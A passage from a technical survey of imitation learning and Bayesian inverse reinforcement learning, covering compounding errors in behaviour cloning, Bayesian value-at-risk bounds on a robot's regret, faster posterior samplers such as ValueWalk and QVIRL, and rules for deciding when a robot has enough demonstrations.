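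This happens because the demonstrations don't show how the system responds off the demonstrated path. Suppose a robot's distance from its path grows by 10% at each step if it does nothing, and the system either keeps it on the same side of the path or moves it to the other side each time. If the expert never strays from the path, the demonstrations don't show which of these the system does. Subtracting 1.1 times the distance cancels the error if the robot stays on the same side, but makes the error 2.2 times as large if it switches sides. No correction that is a fixed multiple of the distance shrinks the error in both cases. A robot with a memory could tell the cases apart by making one correction and observing the result.

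No such trick works for unstable systems with enough dimensions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error on these systems grows as 2ᴴ for every method that learns from expert demonstrations alone, so ten more steps multiply it about a thousandfold. Their theorems describe the worst system of each kind, and the error did not grow this way in Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker, which has continuous actions.

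Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices keep errors from growing exponentially, one by changing the policy and the other by changing the demonstrations. In a stable system, the robot can commit to several actions at a time before looking again, a practice called *action chunking*. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to stability, because the system damps small errors while the robot isn't reacting to them. In an unstable system, the person collecting the data can add random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations to show how the expert recovers, which only works if the expert can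 recover.

Another option is to round continuous actions to a finite set, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the rounding error adds to the error from limited data, and that both grow in proportion to H in the worst case. More demonstrations reduce only the error from limited data, so once that error is small, the robot needs finer rounding to improve further.

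### A measured learning curve

Robots in laboratories learn from far fewer demonstrations than these formulas require. In *FOMI*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a hand-held gripper that works like a pair of scissors and lets people record demonstrations without a robot. They used the recordings to fine-tune π0.5, a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The four tasks were moving fragile chips, inserting a tube, washing a dish and opening a zipped pouch. The team trained a separate policy for each combination of task and number of demonstrations, and ran each policy 22 times.

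| Demonstrations per task | Successes in 88 runs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37 | 42.0% |
| 50 | 52 | 59.1% |
| 100 | 69 | 78.4% |

Joshi and colleagues suggest counting the functions a neural network can represent by allowing 32 bits per parameter. Even a small network with a million parameters would then need about 890 million demonstrations before Foster and colleagues' formula guaranteed a loss of at most 0.2. With 100 demonstrations, which take about an hour to record, the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most about 1.8 million, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. The formula has to allow for every policy the network could represent, and it does not account for what the model learned before fine-tuning.

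The learning curve is more useful than that bound for planning a project, but it gives no guarantee about the next set of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues trained one policy per task at each dataset size and drew each smaller set from the next larger one, so their results do not show how much success varies between different sets of 25 demonstrations. A confidence level would have to account for that variation. The success rates are also estimates, since the outcome of a single run changes the rate for one task by 4.5 percentage points.

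The curve also doesn't show what would happen beyond 100 demonstrations. The failure rate fell by 29% at the first doubling, which matches a rate of 1/√m, and by 47% at the second, which is closer to 1/m. If the 1/m rate continued from the last point, success would reach 95% at about 430 demonstrations; at the 1/√m rate, it would take about 1,900. Progress could also stop before 95%, for example if the hand-held recordings never show something the robot's camera sees.

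How useful a given number of demonstrations is also depends on how people recorded them. With 25 demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 70.5% when operators used a device to control the robot directly, and 42.0% when they recorded by hand with the same device. Shen and colleagues suggest that demonstrations recorded on the robot match what it later sees and how it moves.

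## Bayesian bounds from the rewards that fit the demonstrations

A Bayesian method weights the possible reward functions by how well they explain the demonstrator's choices, and bounds the robot's loss under the plausible ones. The earlier bounds had to hold for the worst reward function or policy in some set, including ones that make the demonstrator's behaviour look absurd.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. Brown and Niekum use that distribution to bound regret.

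### Weighting the possible rewards

Written out in full, the first section's model of the demonstrator gives action a in state s the probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

where Q(s, a), the *Q-value*, is calculated for the reward function R and the sum runs over all the available actions. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over every demonstrated state and action. Multiplying it by the prior, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior. For perfect demonstrators they set β to 100, which makes an action worth 0.05 less than another about 148 times less probable.

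The product has one factor per demonstrated action, so the method can use incomplete recordings and even isolated state-action pairs, which are useless for estimating feature counts.

On the small grid from the first section, suppose the penalty for mud is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely beforehand, and β is 1. The robot plans to take the detour. It loses nothing if the penalty is 3 or more, 0.64 if it is 2, and 1.54 if it is 1. The table shows what happens as the robot watches the demonstrator set off on the detour.

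| Times observed | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 2 | Mud costs 3 or more | Value-at-risk of regret, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 92.2% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 96.9% | 0 |

After two observations, the penalty for mud is still very uncertain, with every value from 4 to 10 having a probability between 10% and 14%. The detour still has a bound of zero because it is the best route for all of these penalties. A policy of driving through the mud would have a value-at-risk of 6.56 after the same two observations. The bound therefore depends on the policy as well as the data, and it can become tight long before the demonstrations identify the reward.

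### Sampling from the posterior

The eight terrain weights can take any value, so their combinations can't all be listed in a table as the ten penalties were. Brown and Niekum therefore draw a sample of reward functions by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). The computer starts from one set of weights and proposes a small change, shifting 0.01 of weight between pairs of terrains so that the absolute values still add up to 1. It solves the grid for the new weights to find the Q-values, then uses these to calculate how probable the new weights are compared with the old ones. If the new weights are more probable, it accepts them. If they are, for example, a third as probable, it accepts them with probability one third and otherwise keeps the old ones. In the long run, the fraction of steps at which the chain's weights are in a given region matches that region's posterior probability.

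Brown and Niekum run the chain for 10,000 steps. They discard the first 100, which depend on the starting point, and keep every 20th step after that, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. This leaves 9,900/20 = 495 reward functions.

They also delete repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that pairs occurring much more often than others can distort the likelihood. On a grid of 81 cells, a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given cell can then supply at most 81 pairs, so a further demonstration adds information only if it visits a new cell. In the small example above, this rule would have deleted the second observation.

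### Reading off the bound

For each of the 495 reward functions, the computer subtracts the value of the robot's policy from the value of the best policy to get the regret, then sorts the 495 regrets from smallest to largest. Since 95% of 495 is 470.25, the 471st regret is a natural estimate of the value-at-risk at α = 0.95. But the sample may by chance contain too few of the reward functions under which the robot does badly, so a cautious user picks a regret later in the list.

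Each sampled regret has probability α of lying below the true value-at-risk. The number that do so behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. It averages Nα, with a standard deviation of √(Nα(1 − α)). Brown and Niekum take the kth smallest regret, where

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). With N = 495 and α = 0.95, the sum is 470.25 + 1.645 × 4.849 − 0.5 = 477.73, so the bound is the 478th smallest regret.

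The formula sets the bound slightly too low. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives the 478th value a confidence of 93.8% and the 479th a confidence of 96.2%, so strictly the bound should be the 479th value. Both calculations also assume that the 495 samples are independent. If neighbouring samples are still correlated after thinning, the margin should be wider.

The formula does not include the number of demonstrations, m. With a hundred times as many samples, the bound would be the 47,105th of 49,500 regrets, at the 95.2nd percentile instead of the 96.6th. More sampling can remove almost the whole margin without any new demonstrations, but it can't reduce the value-at-risk itself, which depends on the posterior. Only more demonstrations or stronger assumptions can narrow the posterior.

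Raising α to 0.99 makes the bound the 494th regret, the second largest in the sample. A higher α needs a longer chain because the bound must be one of the sampled regrets. Even the largest of N independent regrets falls below the true value-at-risk with probability αᴺ, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 samples for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99.

### Results on 200 grids

The experiment on nine-by-nine grids from the first section used this procedure. The robot moved in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and it could start in any of nine cells. Brown and Niekum generated its policy with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm so that they could compare their bound with Syed and Schapire's, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality. The published averages below are all at 95% confidence.

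| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, α = 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 | 98% |
| Bayesian, α = 0.99 | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum's bound reached 0.937 with one demonstration. They calculate that Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the same value. All three values of Syed and Schapire's bound are vacuous because regret on these grids cannot exceed 10.

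Increasing α from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the Bayesian bound by 22% after one demonstration and by 16% after five or nine. Between one and nine demonstrations the bound shrinks by a factor of seven, while the 1/√m rate of Hoeffding's inequality would give a factor of three. The fast rate of 1/m would give a factor of nine, which is closer. That rate is plausible for demonstrators who make no mistakes, but three data points are too few to establish it.

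The demonstrations in the experiment took the nine starting cells in turn, which helped the Bayesian bound because nine demonstrations covered all of them. With random starts, nine demonstrations would cover about six starting cells on average, and covering all nine would take about 25 demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum also drew the true rewards at random from the same set of weights that the robot's prior treated as equally probable. When the prior and the model of the demonstrator are both right, Bayes' rule ensures that regret stays within the 0.95 value-at-risk at least 95% of the time, averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. The 98% therefore shows that the sampling and the margin work, but not how often the bound would hold for a person whose reward is unusual under the prior or who acts differently from the model.

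Brown and Niekum also tested the bounds on worse policies, which they made by taking the best policy for the true reward and replacing its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the bounds became less reliable as the policy got worse, except at α = 0.99. After nine demonstrations, they were correct more than 95% of the time, even for the worst policy. This is a reason to choose the higher α when there are very few demonstrations, particularly if the policy did not come from them.

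### A theorem about the number of demonstrations

The procedure computes a bound from the demonstrations already collected, but it can't be used to predict how many will be enough. Trinh and colleagues therefore recompute the bound as demonstrations arrive and stop when it is low enough.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how long this can take if the robot chooses the states in which the expert demonstrates an action. The target is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. As long as no policy meets the target, some state exists where seeing the expert act would give the robot at least a certain amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that minimum gives a limit on the average number of demonstrated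 actions:

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and h, the initial uncertainty, is at most |S||A|(|A| − 1) · ln 3.

The limit grows faster with confidence here than in the worst-case formulas, because it is proportional to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Going from 95% to 99% confidence multiplies it by five. Halving a small tolerance multiplies it by about four, as before. A larger β reduces the limit, because a more reliable expert reveals more with each action.

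For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, ε = δ = 0.1, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrated actions. In experiments on random ten-by-ten grids with the same β and two possible starting cells, a version of the method that focuses on the cells the robot is likely to visit met the target with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 demonstrated actions. The theorem shows that the process will end, but its limit is too loose to be useful for planning.

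### Ranking three ways of driving

In the driving simulator, the worst-case feature-count bound had favoured a policy that hits other cars. Brown and Niekum gave their Bayesian method the same single demonstration, 100 steps of changing lanes at random while avoiding collisions. The reward function had six features, one for each of five lanes (two of them off the road) and one for collisions. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

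| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bayesian bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Steers into cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The Bayesian bound ranks the three policies correctly because it depends on what the demonstrator did when another car was in the way, rather than on average lane use. If a reward function doesn't penalize collisions, the demonstrator would have made those choices only by chance, so that function receives little weight.

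Brown and Niekum did not define a true reward for this task, so the regret of each policy is unknown and only the order can be checked. The averages also don't show how often a single demonstration would produce the right order.

The value-at-risk can also be used to choose a policy. In another example, the robot saw one demonstration on a small grid of white and red cells and had to plan a route from a second starting cell. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The most probable reward function made red only slightly worse, and the best policy for it took more risk of crossing red cells. Brown and Niekum then modified the policy one cell at a time, always making the change that most reduced the value-at-risk at α = 0.99. The resulting policy avoided red.

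### Solving the task thousands of times

The main practical obstacle is computing time. Each step of the chain proposes a new reward function, and the computer must find the best behaviour for that function before calculating a likelihood. This is quick on a grid of 81 cells, especially if the computer starts from the previous solution. For a task in which learning one good policy takes hours, running 10,000 steps is infeasible.

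Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by working backwards. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values instead of rewards, then calculates the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the best action in the next state)

On the small grid, for example, the detour has a value of −3.439 from the start and −2.71 from the cell below. The reward at the start must then be −3.439 + 0.9 × 2.71 = −1, which is the score for grass. Computing rewards from Q-values this way takes one subtraction per state and action, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires planning the whole task.

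They timed ValueWalk against PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm, on grids where the robot had to infer a separate reward for each cell. The times are in seconds per *effective sample*, which is as much information as one independent sample would give.

| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with a better sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
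| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these speeds, PolicyWalk would take about 34 hours to draw 495 effective samples on the largest grid, and ValueWalk would take just over six minutes. The two methods gave matching posteriors on the nine-cell grid, where the team compared their samples. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking between 2 and 19 hours for three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft.

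### Approximating the posterior

*Variational* methods save time by assuming a shape for the posterior, usually a bell curve, and adjusting its centre and width until it fits. Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced the first such method for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, AVRIL, in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). AVRIL took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

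However, AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, so its posterior is too narrow. On a three-by-three grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 in an unsafe cell, its posterior gave both true values extremely low probability. An overly narrow posterior is dangerous in a performance bound because it leaves out the reward functions under which the robot does badly. The bound then looks as if it came from many more demonstrations than the robot has seen.

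Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by also fitting a distribution to the Q-values. They tested their method, QVIRL, on 100 random eight-by-eight grids with five demonstrations of five steps each, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. They checked how often a cell's true reward lay inside its 90% interval. They also had each method plan for the worst tenth of its own posterior, then scored the resulting policy by its average return over the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior. On this scale, 0 is the true return of a random policy and 100 is the true return of the best policy.

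| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as reliable as ValueWalk's, but its cautious policy does noticeably worse in bad cases. The team suggests that QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less well than the middle. A value-at-risk bound depends on those extremes, so good intervals for individual rewards are not enough to show that the bound is reliable. Anyone who computes such a bound from a variational posterior should test the bound itself on tasks where the true reward is known.

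The same experiment shows that a perfect policy can receive a poor bound. The best policy for the true reward averaged only −4.1 in the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and this policy went through cells that were worth visiting but that the robot had no evidence about.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading method that does not estimate uncertainty.

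### Learning from rankings

Another way to avoid planning is to change what the demonstrations have to explain. In *Bayesian reward extrapolation*, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

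exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

where R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards along the two trajectories. With β = 1, a trajectory that earns 2 more than another should rank above it 88% of the time. Calculating this requires only adding up rewards along existing recordings, so the computer never has to work out the best behaviour.

The team first trained a neural network to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers, then held the network fixed and sampled only the weights on those numbers. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs to compare, and from these a laptop produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. The team estimates that the standard method would need more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor to produce a single reward function.

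The method is fast because it avoids finding the best policy for each sampled reward, but computing regret requires comparing the robot with that policy. Brown and colleagues instead bound the robot's expected return from below, using the 5th percentile across the sampled rewards. This bound is on the scale of the learned reward, so it can rank policies but can't measure how far any of them is from the best.

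In the shooting game Beam Rider, the lower bounds correctly ordered four policies of increasing skill. A fifth policy did nothing until the game timed out after 99,994 steps. It scored no points, but its average predicted return was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 predicted for the best of the other four, because many of the sampled rewards assigned a small positive value to each of its steps. Its lower bound of −1,557 revealed the problem. A reward of −0.016 per step is enough to produce a bound that low over so many steps.

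The bounds were less successful in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A policy that never released the ball received a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 for a weak policy that scored some points. The best policy, which averaged 401 points, received the lowest bound, −370. None of the 12 demonstrations had scored more than 32, so the robot had no evidence of what good play looks like. The team then added one recording of the 401-point policy, ranked above the other demonstrations, and one of the policy that never released the ball, ranked below them. The bound for the 401-point policy rose to 289, and the bound for the policy that never released the ball fell to −13.5. The two recordings corrected the order of the bounds, which a longer chain could not have done.

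On small grids where planning is easy, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than the ranking method when it had more than five optimal demonstrations. The ranking method was better when the demonstrations were flawed and someone had ranked them.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make the updating faster still. Their method describes the uncertainty in a neural network's parameters with a 200-dimensional bell curve and adjusts it after each new comparison, without going back to earlier ones. Learning from 60 comparisons took about a fifth as long as training five separate networks, and less than a fortieth as long as sampling a network's last layer by MCMC. On the one task where they checked calibration, the method's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than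 those of four other methods. Most of their experiments used small networks and simulated answers, and they don't know whether the approach will work for very large models.

A single bell curve suits one person's preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd, none of the methods predicted the answers well. Demonstrations from several people cause the same problem, because a reward function fitted to all of them may not match any one person's preferences.

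*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a sampler that sorts demonstrations into groups while inferring a reward for each group. From 20 trajectories on a ten-by-ten grid, the sampler separated two kinds of demonstrator perfectly. With three kinds, whose routes overlapped, it found the right number of groups but put many trajectories in the wrong one. Spreading a shorter run over eight processors cut the time from 41 seconds to 9, but agreement with the true groups fell from 0.80 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each processor had adjusted the rewards slightly differently, and the program counted the different versions as new groups.

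## Deciding when to stop collecting demonstrations

A robot that can bound its regret from demonstrations can use that bound to decide when to stop collecting them. It recomputes the bound after each demonstration and stops once the bound falls below the tolerance ε. Brown and Niekum proposed this *demonstration sufficiency* rule in 2017. Their example was a hospital robot whose factory settings suit an average patient, but perhaps not one with a particular back injury. An experienced carer would show the robot how to lift that patient until the bound was low enough. The rule also sets a maximum number of demonstrations, after which the robot reports that it has not reached the tolerance.

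How soon the robot stops depends on which bound it uses. In Brown and Niekum's example with several starting cells, the worst-case feature-count bound needed a third demonstration, even though that demonstration added no information about the reward. All their Bayesian bounds averaged less than 0.0074 after the second demonstration, so a robot with a tolerance of 0.01 would have stopped there.

### The procedure

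Trinh and colleagues turned the rule into a full procedure and tested it. The user chooses a tolerance ε for normalised regret and a level α for the value-at-risk. After each demonstration, the robot does the following:

1. It updates the posterior and draws a sample of reward functions by MCMC.
2. It takes the most probable reward function and computes the best policy for it. This is the policy it would use if it stopped now.
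3. For every sampled reward function, it calculates the value of this policy, of the best policy and of a random policy, which together give the normalised regret.
4. It sorts the regrets and reads off the bound on the value-at-risk, including the margin for sampling error.
5. If the bound is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

Apart from sampling error, the robot stops collecting demonstrations when the posterior probability that its regret is at most ε reaches at least α. On five-by-five grids with four kinds of terrain, the bounds on regret were high after one or two demonstrated cells and close to zero after five or six.

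The whole calculation must be repeated for every demonstration, which Trinh and colleagues list as a limitation. At the speeds measured on the 144-cell grids in the previous section, 20 checks would take about four weeks with PolicyWalk and two hours with ValueWalk.

A robot whose bound is too high can also look for a more cautious policy before asking for more data. In Brown and Niekum's scheme, the robot first tries to improve its policy, and the expert gives more demonstrations only if the improved policy still fails. Trinh and colleagues' robot always used the best policy for the most probable reward, so a more cautious policy might have made some of its requests unnecessary.

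### Four simulated tasks

Trinh and colleagues tested the procedure on two tasks with a finite number of states, a grid and a driving simulator, and two with continuous states. The continuous tasks were landing a spacecraft and moving smoothly towards a goal while avoiding a pit of lava. One demonstration was the best action in a randomly chosen state in the finite tasks, and a whole trajectory from a random starting state in the continuous tasks.

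They ran the procedure with α = 0.95 and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.5, and compared it with two simpler stopping rules adapted from other kinds of machine learning. Under the *unchanged-policy* rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. Under the *held-out* rule, it sets aside every ith demonstration and stops when its policy matches the actions in all of those set aside. They tried p from 1 to 5 and i from 3 to 7, then used the two best settings of each rule for the comparison.

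They scored the robot's decisions with the *F1 score*:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP counts the times the robot correctly declared that it had enough demonstrations. FP counts the times it declared this when its true regret was above the tolerance. FN counts the times it did not declare that it had enough, although its regret was within the tolerance. A perfect score is 1.

| Bayesian rule compared with | F1 score | Demonstrations, finite tasks | Demonstrations, continuous tasks |
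|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | Significantly higher | More, by a median of 12% | Significantly fewer |
| Held-out demonstrations | No significant difference | At least 25% fewer | Significantly fewer |

The Bayesian rule scored close to 1.00 at every tolerance in the finite tasks. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that it would have higher F1 scores than both rivals, but the results supported this only for the unchanged-policy rule. The Bayesian rule was about as accurate as the held-out rule but needed less data.

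A policy can stop changing because the last few demonstrations repeated what the robot had already learned, even though important states remain unseen. Held-out demonstrations test the policy on new states, but the robot can't learn from them. The robot also fails this test if it chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, even one that is equally good. In the continuous tasks, where many reward functions fitted the demonstrations, the most probable one kept changing, and both stopping rules required many more trajectories.

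Trinh and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the Bayesian rule and a tolerance of 0.5, in which they gave the robot either clear or ambiguous demonstrations. The robot asked for more demonstrations when given the ambiguous ones, which were correct but either repetitive or consistent with many possible goals. In the finite tasks, the robot needed about 13% fewer demonstrations when it could choose the states itself (see the next section).

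### Improvement over a baseline

Sometimes the robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, and its owner mainly wants to know whether the new one is better. For this case, Trinh and colleagues bound the *percentage improvement over a baseline*:

(value of the robot's policy − value of the baseline) / value of the baseline

To set a lower limit on improvement with 495 sampled reward functions and α = 0.95, the robot takes the 18th smallest improvement, instead of the 478th smallest regret. It stops collecting demonstrations when this limit exceeds the improvement the user asked for.

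In the finite tasks, the F1 score fell from 1.00 to 0.95 as the required improvement rose from 20% to 60%. It stayed at 0.99 in the continuous tasks. Trinh and colleagues attribute the fall to false negatives, in which the robot's policy was already good enough but the conservative lower limit had not yet reached the target. The robot needed demonstrations in about 67% of the states in the finite tasks and about six trajectories in the continuous ones, about the same as with normalised regret.

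Percentage improvement is harder to interpret than normalised regret. On the small grid from the first section, every value is negative, so replacing the route through the mud (−5.5) with the detour (−3.44) gives an "improvement" of −37%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline fixes the sign, but the percentage still depends on where zero is on the reward scale. In a driving task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but with γ = 0.9 it adds 10 to every value. A 20% improvement from 5 to 6 then becomes an improvement of about 7%, from 15 to 16. Demonstrations provide no evidence about which scale is right. Normalised regret avoids the problem because it uses only differences between values.

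### Demonstrations from 11 people

Trinh and colleagues then recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach the robot through a web page. Each person completed six rounds, one for each combination of the three stopping rules and the two finite tasks, without knowing which rule was in use. In the grid task, they saw a randomly generated reward function and gave demonstrations to match it. In the driving task, they wrote their own reward function by weighting the lanes, collisions and leaving the road. They demonstrated one action at a time until the robot signaled that it had enough demonstrations, then rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they wanted. The tolerance was 0.3, with α = 0.95, p = 3 and i = 5.

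| | Bayesian bound | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in data was statistically significant in all four comparisons, but the differences in ratings were not significant in either task, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people used the rating scale differently. Eleven participants is also a small number for detecting a half-point difference. The ratings therefore don't establish that people preferred the policies from the Bayesian rule.

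At the same tolerance, the robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrator, even though some of the people's actions were mistakes (14% on the grid and 8% in driving). The simulated demonstrator picked states at random, while people probably picked states they thought would be informative. A thoughtful teacher may therefore need to give fewer demonstrations than a count from random ones suggests, and a count from thoughtful teachers may be too low for routine recordings.

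### What caution costs

A user can make the rule more cautious by raising α or lowering ε. The table applies the rule to the small grid, with the previous section's ten equally likely penalties for mud and β = 1. The robot plans to take the detour, and the demonstrator takes it every time. Each entry is the number of demonstrations the robot needs before it can stop.

| α | Tolerance of 1 | Tolerance of 0.5 |
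|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 7 |

If the true mud penalty is 5, the detour was the best route all along, and none of these demonstrations improved the policy. The robot still had to request them because it could not yet rule out a penalty of 1 or 2, which would make the detour a mistake. Cautious bounds generally lead to such requests, because a policy often becomes good before there is enough evidence to show it, and a higher α widens that gap.

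On larger problems, tolerance can affect the number of demonstrations needed more than α does. In Brown and Niekum's nine-by-nine grids, reducing the average bound at α = 0.99 from 0.294 to 0.154 took four more demonstrations, from five to nine. Interpolating between their published averages, the bound at α = 0.95 would have reached 0.154 after about eight, so the higher confidence required roughly one more demonstration.

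The right level of caution depends on how harmful it is to declare too early that the robot has enough demonstrations, compared with requesting more than it needs. The F1 score weights these mistakes equally. A robot that makes 90 correct declarations scores 0.95 whether it also makes ten false ones or ten unnecessary requests, but for a robot that lifts patients, the false declarations are much more serious.

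Suppose a false "enough" is K times as bad as an unnecessary request, and the policy is within tolerance with probability p. If an unnecessary request has a loss of 1, stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)K and asking again has an expected loss of p. Stopping is therefore better when p is greater than K/(K + 1). The usual α of 0.95 is appropriate if a false "enough" is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary request, and 0.99 is appropriate if it is 99 times as bad.

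A ratio of 19 seems far too low for lifting patients. But at α = 0.9999, computing a bound with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent samples from the posterior. The bound would also depend on reward functions with a total probability of one in ten thousand, and nobody knows the prior or the demonstrator well enough to trust probabilities that small. Beyond some point, it makes more sense to lower the tolerance or test the finished policy than to raise α.

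The calculation also leaves out whether another demonstration could change the policy. On the small grid, once the robot has seen the demonstrator take the detour, one more observation can't change its plan, because the most probable penalty would still be at least 3. The robot would have to see the demonstrator enter the mud twice before its plan changed. A request that can't change the plan is useful only if more requests may follow, or if the owner would otherwise leave the robot switched off.

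### Checking after every demonstration

Recomputing the bound after every demonstration creates many chances to stop collecting because of a lucky set of data. Medical trials have the same problem. According to the James Lind Library, Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that testing accumulating results ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%, and that each test would have to use a threshold of 1.07% to bring it back to 5%. Giordano (2026), in *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, explains that with no limit on the number of tests, a researcher who keeps collecting data until an average differs significantly from zero will eventually succeed, even if the true value is zero.

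Frequentist bounds on regret have the same weakness, because a 95% confidence level normally applies to a single calculation from a fixed amount of data. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) states that ordinary confidence sets need a sample size or stopping time fixed in advance.

Abbeel and Ng's formula sets the number of demonstrations before collection starts, so looking at the data along the way does no harm if the robot always collects that number. Using the data to choose when to stop is a problem. Suppose the robot measures the gap between its own feature counts and the demonstrator's, adds an allowance for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, and stops when the total falls below ε. It will then tend to stop when chance has made the gap look small.

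One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among a planned number of checks. In Abbeel and Ng's example with four features, keeping 95% confidence across 20 checks raises the requirement from 1.62 million to 2.58 million demonstrations.

If nobody has set a maximum, the robot can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula for one. For observations between 0 and 1, the half-width after m of them is

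0.85 · √((ln ln(2m) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / m)

After 100 observations at 95% confidence, the formula gives a half-width of 0.20, compared with 0.14 from Hoeffding's inequality. The wider interval stays valid no matter when or why collection stops. In Abbeel and Ng's example, the formula would raise the requirement to about 3.5 million demonstrations, a little over twice the original number. Howard and colleagues also give tighter confidence sequences that are harder to compute.

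A Bayesian bound needs no such correction if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof for comparing two hypotheses, and the same argument applies to reward functions. The robot's decision to stop depends only on the demonstrations it has seen, so given those demonstrations, the probability of stopping is 1 under every reward function. Multiplying every likelihood by 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, so the robot can ignore its stopping rule when computing the posterior.

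The resulting guarantee is an average over the prior, and it can be poor for an unusual demonstrator. On the small grid, suppose the robot considers only two penalties for mud, 2 and 5, and gives the lower one a probability of 10%. With β = 1, it watches the demonstrator choose a route at the start until it is 95% sure which route is best. One detour is enough for it to stop and choose the detour.

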